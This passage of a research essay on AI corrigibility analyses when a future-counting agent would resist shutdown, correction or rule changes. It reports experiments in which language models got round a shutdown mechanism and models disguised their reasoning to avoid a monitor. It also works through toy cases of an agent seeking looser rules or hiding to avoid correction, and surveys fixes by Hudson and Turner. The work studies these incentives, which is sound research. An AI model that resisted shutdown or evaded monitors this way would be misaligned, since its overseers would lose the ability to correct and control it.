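Thorstad argues more broadly that existing arguments don't show that it would be hard to shut down an AI system about to cause a catastrophe. An agent that would find it useful to stay on may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that count against resisting, just as someone who would find money useful may have reasons not to rob a bank. Thornley's theorem assumes that agents don't change their beliefs or preferences much when people urgently ask them to stop. Another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either.

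These objections are weaker against the path-counting agent, because its only goal is set by assumption. But nobody has shown that developers would build such an agent or train one by accident, and the calculation for the two wings isn't evidence that they would.

Tests of language models don't settle this either. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger shutdown. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When asked to allow it, the two OpenAI models got round it in 2 per cent of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that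 unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance. The models were trying to finish a task and none aimed to count compliant futures, so the results are no evidence about an agent with that aim.

The legal scholar Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a stop button is useless unless institutions also settle who may press it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but leaves open who may order a suspension. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

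If a counting agent's rules let it ignore orders from unauthorised people, ignoring such an order leaves it 243 futures and obeying leaves it one. It will therefore ignore every order that the rules don't clearly require it to obey.

Perez also recommends several ways to stop a system without relying on its cooperation, such as cutting off its permissions or its computing power. In the hospital, a remote switch could remove the annexe's advantage without any rule against steering. If people were as likely to use the switch there as in the main wing, three rooms in either place would give the agent 151.9 expected futures. But people would also have to notice when something had gone wrong in the annexe, and the agent would still gain from any permitted way of making them less likely to notice.

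## Does it lead an agent to resist changes to its constraints or aims?

An agent that counts compliant futures may resist a change to its rules, welcome it, or be indifferent. The response depends on whose rules define compliance after the change, and on whether the agent counts everything it could still do or only what its changed self would be willing to do. The counting examples below are new.

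### How a change of aims looks to POWER

POWER averages over many reward functions, but each one stays fixed for the whole calculation. The same reward function determines both the agent's first action and the value of everything that happens afterwards. A modeller can therefore represent a change of aims only as a fact about the environment, namely that the agent no longer controls its own moves after some moment.

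Suppose a robot can go to any of three rooms at each step, and the rooms have independent uniform rewards. Its POWER is 3/4. People then correct the robot so that it always goes to one room, the pharmacy. The corrected robot collects an average reward of 1/2 under its original goal, the same as if someone had shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) likewise describes a goal update as being shut down and replaced by a different agent.

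If the original goal gives each room a different reward, the pharmacy is the best room in two of the six versions of that goal, and the robot then has no reason to prevent the correction. In the other four, it does better by preventing it. Small corrections matter less. If the corrected robot still goes to its original best room four times out of five, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.675.

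### Whose rules, and which futures?

The counting agent in the shutdown example is a robot with four rooms, one of which, the ward, is forbidden. It has 243 compliant paths over five steps. Suppose people are about to change the rules, and the robot works out how many compliant futures it would have afterwards.

An agent could judge the futures that follow a change by its current rules (the present standard) or by the rules it will have then (the later standard). It could also count every path that will be physically possible (the possibility reading) or only the paths its changed self would be willing to take (the prediction reading).

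If the robot predicted exactly what its later self would do, it would find a single path, and the count would be 1 or 0 whatever the rules. In the prediction reading used here, the robot therefore predicts which rules its changed self will follow, but not what that self will choose within them. Under the later standard, the prediction and possibility readings give the same count, because the changed robot obeys the later rules.

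| Change to the rules | Present standard, possibility | Present standard, prediction | Later standard | Restricted POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 243 | 243 | 0.750 |
| A second room becomes forbidden | 243 | 32 | 32 | 0.667 |
| The ban moves from the ward to another room | 243 | 32 | 243 | 0.750 |
| People lift the ban | 243 | 243 | 1,024 | 0.800 |

If the rules are tightened to forbid two of the four rooms, the robot has 2⁵ = 32 paths. This gives it a reason to resist the change, unless it counts by the present standard and physical possibility. If preventing the change used up one step and offered no choices, the robot would still have 3⁴ = 81 paths. Losing two steps would leave 27, fewer than the 32 it would have by accepting the change. With a hundred steps left, it would give up as many as 36 of them to keep its present rules.

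Suppose the hospital turns the ward into a storeroom and moves the patients next door, so the ban moves with them. The changed robot is exactly as free as before, so the original robot is indifferent to the update if it uses the later standard. But only two rooms are permitted under both the old and new rules. A robot that combines the present standard with prediction therefore expects 32 compliant paths, and resists this update as strongly as it would resist losing a room.

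The robot would resist even more if the new rules required it to be in the former ward at the fifth step. Then no path the changed robot was willing to take would comply with the old rules, so the count would be zero.

If people lift the ban, the robot may take any of 4⁵ = 1,024 paths, of which 243 obey the old rule. If compliance is judged by the present rules, the count of compliant paths stays at 243, so a robot that maximises the count is indifferent to the change. A robot that maximises the compliant share would resist it. Acting at random among the moves its rules permit, a robot is certain to obey the present ban while the ban is in force, but has only a 0.237 chance of doing so once people lift it. The share-maximising robot would still accept tighter rules, which leave its share at 1. If compliance is judged by the later rules, the count rises to 1,024, so the count-maximising robot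 has a reason to seek looser rules. It would use one of its five steps to get them, since the other four would still give it 4⁴ = 256 compliant paths, more than the 243 it has now.

The possibility reading with the present standard gives 243 in every row, because rewriting a rule doesn't move any walls. A robot that counts this way doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't resist an intruder who deletes its rules.

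Restricted POWER gives the same preferences as the later standard in all four rows. It treats forbidden options as unavailable, but the robot's goal may still assign them reward. If a known goal gives the four rooms different rewards, lifting the ban helps the robot in the quarter of the versions of that goal where the ward is the best room, and hurts it in none. A constrained reward maximiser may therefore have a reason to get rid of its constraints. A robot that counts by the present standard has no such reason, which is a point in favour of counting.

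### Choosing between the readings

An agent's reason for counting compliant futures gives some indication of whether it would resist changes to its constraints. If it keeps futures open to prepare for new rules that people may later impose, resisting such a rule seems to defeat the purpose.

However, this agent can still gain by resisting. In the storeroom example, an agent with three different rooms had a 7/8 chance of still having a permitted one after a new rule. Stopping people from making the rule raises that chance to 1. To remove this incentive, its designers would have to make it treat the arrival of new rules as fixed, so that it prepares for them without trying to influence them.

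Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found a similar three-way split among agents that can rewrite their own utility functions:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It does best by adopting one that gives everything the top score.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do itself damage by accident.
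- A "realistic" agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would do. It makes only harmless changes.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic program uses the bug, but the realistic one does not, because its later self would stop trying to win. They point out that the same foresight will also lead a realistic agent to resist designers who want to fix a mistake in its utility function.

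The later standard resembles the hedonistic agent, and a robot that used it would do best to delete its own rules if those rules allowed it. The present standard resembles the realistic agent when combined with prediction and the ignorant agent when combined with possibility. The match isn't exact. A robot on the possibility reading need not be wrong about what its later self will do, since it may only be counting what that self could do. A realistic agent would object to a modified self that was likely to behave worse by its present utility function. When people lift the ban, the count doesn't reflect this likely worse behavior, because it leaves out the 781 new paths that break the old rule.

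### Replacing the aim

People might instead keep the ban on the ward but replace the robot's aim, telling it to stop counting futures, go to the pharmacy and stay there. On the possibility reading, the robot still has 243 compliant paths. If it predicts what it will actually do with the new aim, it finds only one.

But a robot that predicts its successor so closely should predict itself just as closely, so it also has only one path if it keeps its present aim. It has a reason to resist the change only if it treats its own later choices as open and its successor's as settled.

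The entropy-maximising agents in the experiments don't need this double standard, because they do act at random. Without discounting, such an agent can expect an entropy of ln 243, or about 5.49, over the five steps, while its successor's entropy would be zero. The agent would therefore have a reason to resist being given any definite task, even a harmless one.

### What Turner and Gallow show

Turner's prediction that agents would resist correction comes from the abstract of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The theorems behind it concern deactivation and keeping options open, and none of them includes an agent whose reward function changes while it is running. Extending them to correction requires the additional assumption that a corrected agent loses access to outcomes it would have preferred, as the robot sent to the pharmacy did. That assumption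 is often reasonable, but its force depends on how far the correction departs from the original goal.

The dissertation's results on retargetable decision rules don't fill this gap either, despite the name, because they compare what a procedure would do under different settings. A training method may respond readily to whatever reward its designers choose and still produce an agent that resists any later change.

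Gallow does include a change of desires. In his example, an agent called Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She evaluates both options by her present desires. If she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires is never worse, and it is better whenever she prefers b, which is half the time.

Gallow also considers a version of Sia who may care about whether her desires change. She compares getting *a* with changed desires to the better of getting *a* or *b* with her present desires. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her present desires. If the values of the three outcomes are independent and have the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is two thirds.

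The bias arises because Sia can choose between two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but has only one if she changes them. A counting agent would find the same two-to-one advantage under the prediction reading, but no advantage under the possibility reading, because both prizes are still available after the change.

Gallow does not claim that this holds for every decision. He describes a Sia who wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want to press only the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want to press only the left one, so the best way to pursue her current goal is to take an action that changes it. He expects the bias to carry over to many other decisions, but he doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions she will face.

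Some philosophers deny that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* presents the usual argument for keeping them, which is that if someone makes a paperclip maximiser want as few paperclips as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reply in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal does not, by doing so, fail to take the means to a goal it has.

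Their argument concerns what rationality requires. It suggests that valuing the future by one's present utility function needs its own defence, but it doesn't affect what follows once an agent does so, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does by definition. Judging an agent's later compliance by its present rules seems to need a defence too, since the idea of counting compliant futures doesn't require it.

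### A rule against resisting correction

Suppose the robot's present rules forbid it from blocking a correction that an authorised person has ordered. As with the duty to accept shutdown, the robot obeys the order, but the rule doesn't cover what it does before anyone gives one.

Hudson shows the problem in a small grid world. An agent's path to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button off the path disables these requests. If the designers do nothing, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If they forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes out of its way to trigger them. They could also forbid pressing the button, but Hudson argues that this approach doesn't generalise, because there may be too many ways of preventing requests for people to list them all, and the agent may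 notice some that people missed.

A robot that counts its compliant futures has the same incentive. Suppose the rules let it take either a busy corridor or a back corridor. In the busy corridor, a supervisor will probably see how clumsily it handles trolleys, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she will then forbid it to enter a second room, with five steps still to go. In the back corridor nobody will see it, but the trip uses up one of the five steps.

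- The busy corridor gives an expected count of 0.1 × 243 + 0.9 × 32 = 53.1, using the later standard or the prediction reading.
- The back corridor gives 3⁴ = 81.

A robot that takes a back corridor to make sure nobody thinks of correcting it has not resisted any correction. Carey and Everitt describe corrigibility as following a person's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. A list of forbidden acts is unlikely to cover every inappropriate influence.

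Hudson's own solution changes how the agent scores its actions. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, so it gains nothing from detours to prevent updates. Its reward for each action is its prediction of how well that action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates. It receives this reward whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. It also maximizes only its immediate reward, so the goals its later self pursues don't affect its choices. In the grid world, its best action is to walk straight to the target and accept any request.

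Hudson proves that this works for a broad class of goals without reducing performance. It produced the intended behaviour in grid-world experiments. With language models, a version written into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

This scoring gives the busy corridor 243 and the back corridor 81, so the robot no longer hides. If using the back corridor put the robot at no disadvantage, the two would tie. Hudson acknowledges this limit and recommends making it at least slightly disadvantageous for an agent to interfere with updates.

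The proof covers goals expressed as discounted rewards, so it applies to a count only by analogy. It also requires that reward under the original goal not depend directly on which goal the agent has. A count by the later standard seems to fail this condition, because the rules in force later determine which futures the agent counts.

Turner developed another approach, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for actions that change its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one of his grid worlds, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch. Disabling the switch would greatly change what the agent could achieve, so the penalty leads it to accept shutdown.

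A penalty on changes in the count would likewise discourage the robot from blocking a tighter rule, since blocking it would raise the count from 32 to 243. But this method suits agents with some other task, and the robot's only aim is to raise the count. If the penalty per path is larger than the reward per path, the robot never does anything to increase its count, and if it is smaller, the robot still resists the tighter rule.

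Designers also have to make sure that each correction preserves the rule against resisting correction. Suppose they lift all the robot's rules for a trial and forget to keep that one. By the later standard, the robot has 1,024 futures. Putting the ban on the ward back would cut them to 243, and this time no rule stops the robot from resisting that change.
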